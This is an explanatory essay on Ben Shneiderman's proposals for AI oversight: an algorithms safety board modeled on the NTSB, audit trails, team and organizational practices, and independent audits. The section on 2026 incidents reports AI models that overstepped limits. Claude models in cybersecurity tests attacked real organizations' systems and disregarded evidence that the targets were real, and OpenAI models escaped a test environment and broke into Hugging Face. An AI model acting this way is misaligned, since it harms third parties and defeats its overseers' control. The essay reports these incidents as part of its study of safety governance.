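# Ben Shneiderman's governance proposals for reliable, safe and trustworthy human-centered AI

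## The 2016 proposal for a National Algorithms Safety Board

Ben Shneiderman is an American computer scientist at the University of Maryland, known for his work on interface design, including the hyperlink and improvements to the touchscreen keyboard. In 2016 he proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, an independent body that would investigate algorithm failures that cause serious harm, much as US investigators examine plane crashes. Independent oversight later became part of a broader set of 15 recommendations, listed by the University of Maryland Human-Computer Interaction Lab (2020). Maryland Today reported that he returned to the board proposal in a 2023 essay.

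The proposal rests on a view of design that Shneiderman calls human-centered AI (HCAI). Engineers had long placed systems on a single scale from full human control to full computer autonomy, so more automation meant less control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman split this scale into two axes. He argued that designers should usually aim for high levels of both human control and automation, and should judge a system by how well people perform with it. For example, a surgical robot can let a surgeon make finer incisions. He allows exceptions such as airbags, which must deploy too quickly for human control. Under this view, people are also responsible for a system's failures. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017), he called computers "no more intelligent than a wooden pencil" and placed all responsibility with the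 people who develop, sell and operate them.

### The NTSB and the crashes behind it

Shneiderman modeled his proposal on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines. According to the NTSB's *History and Mission*, investigators examine the accident, then the board determines its "probable cause" and issues safety recommendations meant to prevent similar accidents.

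The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a rule. Lush and Hinton, in *National Transportation Safety Board*, write that this lack of enforcement power sets it apart from other agencies. The NTSB sends its recommendations to whoever could act on them, very often the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and may decline them.

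According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, the agency has issued more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 that it has closed. That rate is high for nonbinding advice, although it excludes recommendations still open. It is high partly because the FAA can order every airline to comply with a recommendation it accepts. An algorithms board would have had no regulator with that power for many of the systems it might examine.

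Congress took almost fifty years to separate investigation from regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for promoting the airlines, licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and finding out why planes crashed, so the department was investigating an industry it was supposed to help grow. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, a 2026 essay by Aleksandar Bauranov in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the changes that followed particular crashes. After a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach, public grief forced the department to release its accident reports for the first time. A 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, and the political fight over that investigation led to an independent Air Safety Board.

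By the dates in Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, Congress created that board in 1938, and the new Civil Aeronautics Board took over its work in 1940, combining it with safety rulemaking and the economic regulation of airlines. In 1956 two planes collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress responded by creating the Federal Aviation Agency, the forerunner of today's FAA, but left accident investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board. The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which funded it and provided administrative support. A 1974 act moved it out of the department, effective April 1975. Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent from any other" agency, since the department's own rules and operations might have helped to cause an accident.

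It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety record is due to this arrangement. Bauranov puts fatal accidents at about 10 per 100 million miles flown in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. Much of that fall came before the NTSB became independent, and licensing, aircraft certification and air traffic control must also have contributed. The history does support the case for separating investigation from regulation, since Congress twice gave investigation to a body that also regulated the airlines and later reversed both decisions.

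### Planning, monitoring and retrospective analysis

Shneiderman published his proposal on November 29, 2016, as an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It opens with a driverless-car death. The case in the news that year involved a Tesla Model S in Florida that hit a truck its Autopilot system had failed to detect. The car was not fully driverless, since Tesla tells drivers to pay attention while Autopilot is on, as MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* noted at the time. Shneiderman then turns to algorithms in general. In a passage that Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* quotes, he calls them vital to economies, defense and health care, and concludes that "some independent oversight will be helpful".

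The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) already investigated car crashes, which makes a crash in one respect an odd place to start. In June 2016 its chair, Christopher Hart, told the National Press Club that the agency was already working with industry and regulators on driverless cars, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. The NTSB later examined the Tesla's software, and its report, which Shneiderman quotes in his 2020 paper, criticized automation introduced "'because we can' without adequate consideration of the human element". But the NTSB could investigate that software only because it was steering a car. It had no such authority over trading programs or programs that screen job applicants, where a new board would make the most difference.

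The article divides independent oversight, meaning review by people outside the organization that builds or runs a system, according to when the review happens.

Planning oversight takes place before a system goes into use and is modeled on the zoning board. Shneiderman explained on the radio that a board reviews the plans for a house, and once the house is built, an inspector visits and issues a certificate of occupancy. Inspectors can do this because building codes specify what to check. Software had no equivalent, and he expected that industries would need a decade or more to develop one.

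Continuous monitoring takes place while the system runs. Shneiderman compares it to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises large banks in ordinary times as well as in crises. An algorithm can pass an early review and still fail later on cases unlike its training data. Quartz gives the example of a program that beat dermatologists at spotting skin cancer in photographs but might miss the disease in darker-skinned patients, because its developers had trained it mostly on white skin. A review of the plans could overlook this gap, but someone monitoring the results would have a fair chance of noticing it. Monitoring would presumably need the most staff because it is continuous.

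Retrospective analysis of disasters follows the model of the NTSB, which investigates a failure, then publishes a report and recommendations that others can read and dispute.

The National Algorithms Safety Board that Shneiderman proposed would mainly do retrospective analysis. It would sit outside any government agency and could investigate but not regulate. It would later check whether anyone had followed its recommendations. Shneiderman also allows that industry might start the board voluntarily.

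That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. The attraction of an industry board is that it could start work without waiting for Congress. Yet Shneiderman says in the same article that investigators need legal power to do their work, and companies cannot give a board that power by agreeing to set one up. They could sign contracts promising access, but a firm that expects a lawsuit has good reason to withhold its records from a board it is free to leave. The NTSB gets its authority from statute, and it is unclear how a voluntary board would acquire anything similar.

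The board's job also became less clear as Shneiderman explained it to wider audiences. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), the slides for his lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London on May 30, 2017, lists both subpoena power and "powers to enforce recommendations". The NTSB has never had the power to enforce its recommendations. Quartz's report on the lecture described a board with both ongoing and retroactive oversight. Ten days after the lecture, the host of Science Friday introduced it as a "regulatory body" and asked whether it would have teeth. Shneiderman wanted it to have enough power for real investigations, "possibly subpoena power", along with open procedures and public reports. He left open whether anyone could enforce the recommendations.

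A nurse who called in to the program then suggested a professional society that would set standards and certify people against them. Shneiderman found this reasonable, and used his last minute to point out that the NTSB is useful even though it is not a regulator. He granted that planning oversight comes closer to regulation. He is probably best read as making two proposals under one name, one for a board that investigates and one for a system of prior review that somebody with regulatory power would have to run.

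In both the lecture and the radio interview, he also criticized software contracts. He said on the radio that most contain "hold harmless" terms, under which the customer agrees not to pursue the developer for losses. He wanted those terms removed, and his lawyer friends had told him that existing liability law would then probably be good enough. He expected insurers to push for safer software as they had for safer buildings. He gave the airbag as an example of the learning he hoped for. By his figures, airbags save about 2,500 lives a year, but early versions killed about 100 people a year, many of them children, until engineers improved the design.

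Liability suits can conflict with safety investigations. US law keeps NTSB reports out of evidence in suits for damages, so manufacturers risk less by being frank with investigators. If an algorithms board published findings that plaintiffs could use as evidence, developers would have more to lose by cooperating, and the board would depend more on subpoenas. Shneiderman did not address this problem in the interview.

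### Audit trails and the ethical black box

Aviation investigators get much of their evidence from two recorders. One stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls, and the other stores the sound in the cockpit. Shneiderman wants software to keep a similar audit trail of what the system and its operators did, and when. In 2017 he complained that algorithms had no logging standard comparable to the flight recorder's, and that no one had tools to search "a million or a billion lines" of such a log for the pattern behind a failure.

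The loss of Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how much flight recorders matter. In 2017, Quartz and the host of Science Friday both attributed the crash to an autopilot failure, an explanation that would have led people to look for a software bug. According to Bauranov, investigators searched the ocean floor for two years, at an estimated cost of $40 million, and established that ice had disabled the speed sensors, the autopilot had then disengaged, and the pilots had mistakenly held the plane in a stall. Because of these findings, Airbus replaced the speed probes on its A330 and A340 planes, and airline pilots around the world had to train for stalls at high altitude.

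Shneiderman concedes in the PNAS article that algorithmic accidents are harder to see than crashes. His London slides quote the mathematician Cathy O'Neil on algorithms that "slam doors in the face of millions of people", but a rejected applicant may not know that a program made the decision, let alone that it made a mistake. The mistake may show up only when someone compares thousands of decisions. An audit trail for a lending program therefore has to reveal that an accident took place at all, which a flight recorder never has to do. The board would also have trouble knowing when to open a case.

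Winfield and Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant data on its internal status. They argued that without such a device, nobody could reliably discover why a robot had caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots.

Alan Winfield, a professor at the University of the West of England, and his colleagues then built several prototypes, including one for a small research robot called the e-puck. Their draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), specifies a device or software module that securely records sensor data, actuator data (what the motors did) and control decisions for use after an accident or near miss. In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*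 (Robohub, 2022), Winfield adds that designers could use the same data for debugging, and that a robot could use it to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?"

The 2022 draft standard was version 0.1, and Winfield called it incomplete. It starts on the part of a scheme that engineers can write by themselves, covering which data to save and in what format, for social robots only. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already said that a working scheme would also need protocols for certifying, fitting and maintaining the boxes, with different standards for different applications and a single compulsory one for driverless cars. Aviation has rules of this sort.

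*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* also makes the boldest claim for the device, that it would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for the robot in question because its decisions pass through an "ethical governor", a separate component that reasons explicitly about which actions are acceptable. A log of the governor's successive states therefore amounts to a log of its reasons. A system that has learned its behavior from data usually has no such component. The recorder can store the system's inputs, outputs and internal numbers, but an investigator may still be unable to tell what those numbers mean.

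Two fatal crashes in 2018 show that some crash records explain more than others. In March, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot struck a concrete divider in California, killing its driver. A week later, Tesla published information from the car's recorder, which EEJournal reproduces. It said that Autopilot was engaged, the driver had received warnings earlier in the trip, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds. Tesla chose what to publish, and nearly all of it concerns the driver. It does not explain why the car steered as it did.

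An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona the same month, and the record of that crash was more detailed. A *Guardian* article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes how the software's classifications changed. When the object was about six seconds away, the software could not identify it. It then classified the object as another car, which it predicted would drive away. It identified a woman with a bicycle only at the last second. This sequence is useful to an investigator, who can ask, for instance, why the car did not slow down while the classification was uncertain. But the investigator cannot tell from the log why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a car.

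Software investigators have the advantage of being able to run the system again. Bauranov points out that robotaxis leave replayable evidence in their camera footage, laser scans and logs. If a company has kept the exact version of the model, an investigator can change one input at a time and see when the decision changes. That may be enough for a finding of probable cause, which has never required a full account of a pilot's thinking. But the company must preserve both the model and the logs, and give them to investigators. A decade after the PNAS article, Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) was still recommending that organizations deploying AI agents require access to incident-relevant records and independent review.

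### The case against a general regulator

Shneiderman's proposal was one of many for new oversight bodies. The R Street Institute (2023), a US think tank, surveyed proposals that included a Federal Robotics Commission, an AI Control Council and a counterpart to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Critics of new oversight bodies have mostly objected to the FDA model. *An FDA for Algorithms* argues for a federal agency that would review algorithms before they reach the market and keep out the unacceptably dangerous ones.

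In 2018 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors wide adoption of AI, opposed creating a commission to regulate algorithms and forcing companies to explain publicly how their algorithms decide. It argued that both measures would reduce the use of AI and so hold back social and economic progress, and that developers and their customers already have strong incentives to remove flaws. It also thought a single regulator for all algorithms made no more sense than a single regulator for all human decisions, because the risks and the expertise needed differ so much between uses.

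The argument about lost adoption barely applies to a board that only investigates. Such a board approves nothing in advance, so it cannot delay a product, and it mostly burdens companies whose systems have already failed. The argument applies fully to planning oversight, because a zoning board for algorithms would delay some projects and stop others, as real zoning boards do.

In later comments to the US government, the Center for Data Innovation (2023) stressed a trade-off between transparency and accuracy, citing research by Stanford and Chicago scholars. If a regulator insists on models simple enough to understand completely, such as a formula with ten variables, it gives up the predictive performance of complex ones. An audit trail avoids this trade-off because it leaves the model, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. It does require storage and some care over privacy.

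Shneiderman and the Center for Data Innovation disagree about whether developers bear the consequences of their failures. If they do, the Center is right that developers will work to prevent failures. Shneiderman objects that "hold harmless" contracts often protect developers from those consequences.

The point about expertise is harder for Shneiderman to answer. Congress set up the NTSB because it believed one organization could do more for safety than separate agencies for each mode of transport, which gives some support to the idea of a general board. But investigations of planes, trains and ships have a lot in common. A board that investigated a trading program one month and a cancer detector the next would have to borrow most of its specialists, and many of the people who know such systems well work for the companies that build them.

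## The 2020 recommendations for software teams and organizations

Companies, governments and professional bodies have written many statements of AI ethics. By August 2021, Shneiderman put the number of policy documents on responsible AI at more than 400. Many list the same principles, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, but a programmer can accept them all and still not know what to test. Shneiderman told VentureBeat that "ethics are fine," but "the shift is towards what do we do?"

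In *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020), Shneiderman makes 15 recommendations, grouped into three levels by who would carry them out. Five practices for software teams aim to make systems reliable. Five for managers aim to build a safety culture, the habits and management practices that give safety priority in an organization's daily work. The other five concern independent oversight of a whole industry. His 2022 book makes government regulation a fourth level. A company could adopt the ten practices for teams and managers without waiting for a new law or agency.

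Shneiderman took most of these practices from software engineering, aviation and medicine, and it is still partly uncertain whether they work as well for AI. Research Features noted in a profile of his work that each recommendation needs research to validate it and that no industry is likely to carry out all 15. Shneiderman expects wide adoption to take decades. In August 2021 he briefly summarized the whole scheme in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, and replied to two objections from skeptics.

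### Five practices for software teams

To see how the five practices fit together, suppose a woman who runs her own cleaning business applies to a bank for a $20,000 loan, and the bank's model rejects her application.

The bank's audit trail would hold her application as the model received it, the model's version, her score (say an 86% predicted chance of repayment, against a cutoff of 90%) and the name of the loan officer who signed the refusal. According to Research Features, the trail should also show who designed, coded, tested and revised the system, so that an investigator can trace a fault to its origin. Shneiderman pairs the trail with analysis tools, which he had found lacking in 2017. Good logs can also help undo harm. Shneiderman pointed out in early 2020 that when trading programs cause a "flash crash" and lose billions of dollars in minutes, market managers with adequate logs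 can often repair the damage. A bank could likewise find everyone affected by the same fault and reconsider their applications.

Software engineering workflows cover the steps from asking users what they need to collecting, cleaning and labeling the data. Machine learning needs more of this work than ordinary programming because the model derives its rules from the data. Shneiderman recommends plotting the data to look for errors, gaps and odd clusters. At the bank, a chart of applicants' incomes has a spike at zero because the import program has been turning blank income fields into zeros, including the cleaner's. Self-employed people often leave the field blank because they have no employer's payslip to copy from. Other faults are harder to see on a chart. For example, the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so its data contain nothing on whether the applicants it refused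 would have repaid.

The next recommendation is verification and validation testing. Verification checks that software meets its specification, and validation checks that it works for real people in real conditions. The bank might verify that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. To validate the model, the bank could hold back 10,000 old loans during training, compare the model's predictions with what those borrowers did, and repeat the test with loans from a region it has just entered. Shneiderman asks for separate datasets for each context of use, and for usability tests with typical users, who here include the loan officers.

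Passing tests once is not enough, because the conditions a system works in can change. Google Flu Trends predicted flu outbreaks well at first, but Google withdrew it after two years because, in Shneiderman's account, its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms and in people's behavior.

For the bias test, suppose the model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 420 of 1,000 from another. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.70. US employment regulators use a minimum of 0.80 as a rule of thumb when they examine hiring, so by that standard the gap is large enough that the bank should explain it.

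The ratio doesn't show why the approval rates differ. Applicants in the second group may have larger debts, or the model may underrate people in that group who would have repaid. To find out, the bank can check how many past borrowers who repaid their loans would have been approved by the model. If it would have approved 85% of those in the first group and 70% of those in the second, it wrongly rejects people in the second group more often. The false zeros could be part of the reason, if that group includes more self-employed people. If correcting them raised the second group's approval rate to 48% and left the first group's at 60%, the ratio would be 0.80, and a gap of 12 percentage points would remain. Shneiderman also wants the people affected to take part in bias testing, and they might have told the bank sooner how many of them are self-employed.

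The last of the five practices is an explainable user interface. Lenders usually explain a refusal afterward, in a letter with a reason such as "insufficient income". Slides for a 2021 talk, *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), contrast a mortgage report of this kind with a "prospective" interface, which people explore in advance so that the outcome does not confuse or surprise them. The cleaner would move sliders for the amount and the repayment period and watch the result change. She might find that the model would approve $14,000, or $20,000 over a longer period. She would also see "annual income: $0" on the screen and know that the bank had made a mistake. The sliders might also teach dishonest applicants which figures to falsify, but the bank has to check those figures anyway.

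### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Many laws rely on people like the loan officer, who also had the application on screen and signed the refusal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for a person to supervise an algorithm's individual decisions. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

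Green found that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges regularly overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

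Explanations have not reliably helped. In studies Green cites, they did not improve how people used predictions, and they sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. One study found this effect even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise warns that people accept AI advice too readily when the explanations are polished or checking takes effort. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

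Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. People also do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, and the bank could arrange that cheaply.

Green's findings are a problem for a design philosophy based on the idea that human control improves results. But Shneiderman judges a system by how well people perform with it, which the bank can measure. It could slip applications with known errors into the officers' work and count how many they catch with and without the explanations. If the explanations make no difference, the bank should stop counting the officer's signature as a safeguard. Green wants governments to meet a similar standard. An agency would have to publish evidence that its form of human oversight works, and could not use the algorithm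 until the public had reviewed and approved its case.

The cleaner can spot this mistake more easily than the officer because she knows her own income. Green's evidence is mostly about people judging whether a prediction is right, which is much harder than spotting a false fact about oneself. But she could not learn from even the best interface that the model approves fewer people from her ethnic group. The bank would have to find that in its bias tests, so an explainable interface is a poor reason to do less testing.

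### Five practices for organizations

A team can do this work only if its managers allow the time, so Shneiderman's recommendations for organizations begin with leadership commitment. He asks leaders to restate their commitment to safety often and to back it with hiring, repeated training and openness about failures. He also makes hiring and training a separate recommendation. Job advertisements should mention safety, and some organizations may need specialists from fields such as forensics or ethnography, the close study of how people live and work.

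Aviation offers the clearest model for the recommendation on reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can confidentially report mistakes and hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, such as straying from an assigned altitude, if the person reported it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

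Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. They also show how someone prevented the harm. If a loan officer at the bank corrects a zero income before the model runs, nobody suffers and the log shows an ordinary approval. Unless the officer reports it, the same fault may cause the next applicant to be refused a loan. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes using such feedback to revise a system's design and the responsibilities of the people around it. It also recommends that audits not be punitive, because people may change their behavior when they expect one.

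Shneiderman proposes that an internal review board act on the reports. His model is the hospital review board, which meets monthly to discuss incidents, and he credits such reviews with large gains in patient safety. A company's board could include managers, staff and others. It would discuss failures, near misses and future plans, and celebrate times when people handled a serious problem well. Its weakness is that the members usually depend on the organization whose decisions they review.

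*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most AI companies' frameworks lacked mechanisms for independent oversight of safety decisions. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% for having an established board committee responsible for AI safety, and no other company scored above 25%.

The tenth recommendation is to align with industry standards. Companies would take part in bodies such as the IEEE, an engineers' association, and the International Standards Organization. Shneiderman also points to AI versions of the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading how well an organization manages its software development. Standards would let outsiders compare one bank's bias tests with another's, unless the industry has written the standards to be easy to pass.

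### The objections from cost and commitment

Critics told Shneiderman that AI moves too fast for most teams to follow the five engineering practices. He replies that companies now release partially tested software, and that changing this would make products safer and more reliable. He says audit trails take effort at the start but save money later by reducing failures.

The engineering practices save money for whoever pays for the failures they prevent. A lender that refuses a good customer a loan loses some interest and may never learn of its mistake, while the customer may lose a business. In such cases the practices could benefit society and still cost the lender more than they save it, so critics may be right that teams will choose not to adopt them. Shneiderman's argument for the practices is stronger for products such as surgical robots, whose failures are visible and lead to lawsuits.

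The other objection is that pressure from schedules, budgets and competitors will make companies' commitment to safety "modest and fleeting". Shneiderman answers that companies can publish annual safety reports, with standard measures and independent oversight. He concedes that organizations may take years to mature enough to make serious commitments. In 2026, events at two leading AI companies tested their safety culture.

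### Anthropic's disclosures

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems in three incidents across 141,006 test runs.

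In the tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, it did, and it attacked real targets. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began and notified the organizations four days later. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

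Much of what Anthropic did follows Shneiderman's recommendations closely. The logs existed, and the company searched them and published failures that the victims had not detected. It invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviewers look for weak procedures instead of someone to punish, and listed checks that it and its contractor could have made. It also promised more monitoring of test records and stricter checks on contractors.

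A skeptic would point out that Anthropic began looking only after a competitor's disclosure. The company had an audit trail but was not analyzing it well enough, and it acknowledged that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of the logs would have helped it find the problem sooner.

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the July report's explanation that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own conduct. After further study, it judged that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

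Anthropic deserves credit for a correction that made its models look worse. But its staff found the missing records while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate. The agreement gave METR wide access to records and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The prospect of outside review improved the company's own search, which supports Shneiderman's reply to the skeptics.

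### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI that autumn centered on whether, and on what terms, employees may talk to outside evaluators. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had violated its protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company spoke of a "breach of trust" on October 9. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of the alleged violations.

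The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups, that they followed the working norms of the time. They worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, with everyone "left guessing where the line is".

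It is unclear from the public record who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting sensitive information, some of which could help attackers, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work. The researchers say their jobs required the contacts with outsiders that they describe. No one has published figures on whether OpenAI's staff have raised fewer concerns since.

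The dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who cannot tell what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything that resembles it, including permitted conversations with evaluators. A board committee does not by itself remove such doubts, even one like OpenAI's, which was among the two best-scoring in the 2025 comparison of safety frameworks. Aviation deals with them by publishing its conditions, so pilots can read in advance which violations the FAA will overlook, how soon to file and what the waiver excludes. A similarly specific rule on what staff may share with evaluators such as METR would protect employees and make a real breach easier for OpenAI to prove.

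## Independent oversight of an industry

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to let METR investigate. Shneiderman's last five recommendations are meant to put outside pressure on companies that would rather not allow such investigations.

He adds this level partly because a team can test its own component thoroughly and still know little about the whole system. The bank that refused the cleaner's loan might buy income data from one supplier, a scoring model from another and fraud checks from a third. Each product could pass its maker's tests, but the combination could still fail, for instance if the data supplier leaves missing incomes blank and the scoring model treats blanks as zeros. Any supplier could also update its product after testing, so the system making decisions may differ from the one that passed.

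Shneiderman offers the recommendations to provoke discussion, which he says could lead to validated and widely used practices. Validation will be hardest at the industry level, because an insurance market is much harder to trial than a bias test, which a company can try out in a week.

### Government regulation

Recommendation 11 is government regulation. Many AI executives and officials fear that it would slow innovation. Shneiderman replies that careful regulation can speed innovation, as he believes it did for car safety and fuel efficiency. He criticizes an earlier US government memorandum that set out ten principles for overseeing AI but then suggested that the private sector might develop voluntary standards instead.

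In his 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman moves government to its own level and renumbers the recommendations. The new arrangement is clearer because auditors, insurers and campaigners can start work without a new law, but only a government can force an unwilling company to deal with them.

US states acted before Congress did. California and New York passed transparency laws for developers of powerful general-purpose models. The Illinois legislature then passed a similar bill, SB 315, which differs mainly in requiring independent third-party audits, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The column also described an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 as a turn toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security.

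### Audits on the accounting model

In Recommendation 12, Shneiderman suggests that accounting firms could also review their clients' AI projects and recommend improvements. These firms already examine companies' financial statements and certify that the statements are accurate, truthful and complete.

In 2021 Falco, Shneiderman and 18 colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. The group included Christopher Hart, the former NTSB chair, as well as Winfield and Jirotka, who had proposed the ethical black box. The paper concentrates on systems that make consequential decisions and act on them automatically, in fields such as healthcare, transport and financial trading. An outside auditor would check three things: assessments, audit trail and adherence.

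A company carries out the assessment before it puts a system into use. It lists the risks to everyone the system might affect, not only its users, and records how it has reduced them. It also has to revisit the assessment later, because the assumptions behind a model can go out of date. Once the system is in use, the audit trail records what it does.

Adherence means obeying the rules of each place and industry in which the system works. For example, a robot in an assisted-living home might have to meet both its city's privacy rules and national healthcare rules. The authors propose a national oversight board for each industry to settle doubtful cases, with local chapters where needed. They admit that this creates more regulators, but expect the benefits of small, specialized ones to outweigh the drawbacks. This proposal moved Shneiderman close to the Center for Data Innovation's view that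 one regulator for all algorithms makes little sense.

Falco and colleagues model the whole scheme on financial auditing. The United States introduced its Generally Accepted Accounting Principles in 1973, and by their account the Securities and Exchange Commission made publicly traded companies adopt them in less than 18 months. Because auditors check accounts against shared rules, investors can rely on the accounts of a company they know little about. Falco and colleagues want similar rules for AI audits, each with only two possible results, compliant or noncompliant.

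Some requirements are easy to write as yes-or-no rules. For example, an auditor can check whether a lender has kept every application for five years. It is much harder to write such a rule for whether the lender's bias tests were good enough. The authors acknowledge that nobody had yet developed minimum specifications for highly automated systems, and that their framework would need testing on systems in use. Until such specifications exist, auditors can confirm that a company kept its commitments, but they have no agreed basis for judging whether those commitments were adequate.

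The authors expect insurers, courts and government agencies to enforce the audits. Agencies could fine companies or shut them down, although the authors would rather start with incentives such as tax benefits. Courts could come to treat an audit as part of the care they expect from a company.

They also raise the possibility of a no-fault scheme, similar to workers' compensation, that would pay victims without requiring them to prove who was to blame. Developers could then document their mistakes instead of hiding them for fear of a lawsuit. This would ease the conflict between lawsuits and safety investigations that Shneiderman left unresolved in 2017. But it would also remove some of the pressure he hoped liability would put on developers, unless developers with bad records had to pay more into the scheme.

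### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient. Shneiderman sees an advantage in the close relationships that accounting firms often develop with their clients' internal audit committees, because they create a good chance that clients will carry out the firms' recommendations.

He may well be right, since managers are more likely to take advice from people they trust. But an auditor on good terms with a client will also find it harder to publish a damning opinion. Outsiders cannot see the private advice, so they have to rely on the published opinion.

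Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a bigger problem for Falco and colleagues' argument than they suggest by treating it as an exception in an otherwise trusted system. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a professional license and a worldwide reputation to protect, yet it approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banning those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

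The authors' remedy is to license AI auditors. Professional societies, trade organizations or federal bodies could fine or disbar unethical auditors, and ideally the penalty would outweigh anything a client might pay for a false result. This should deter outright lies. Leniency is harder to punish because an auditor can defend it as a matter of judgment, and AI audits currently involve a great deal of judgment.

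### The verification organizations before Congress

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the draft, a federal center would license "independent verification organizations". Developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire one of these organizations for audits twice a year.

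The verifier would check that the developer was complying with the law and judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This judgment is very different from applying the yes-or-no rules in the 2021 paper.

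The draft would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Some protection may be justified, because the damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt a verifier, and without protection few firms might enter the business. But a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its license, probably after the harm was done. Trahan's office does not list this immunity in its summary of the bill that followed.

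The audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

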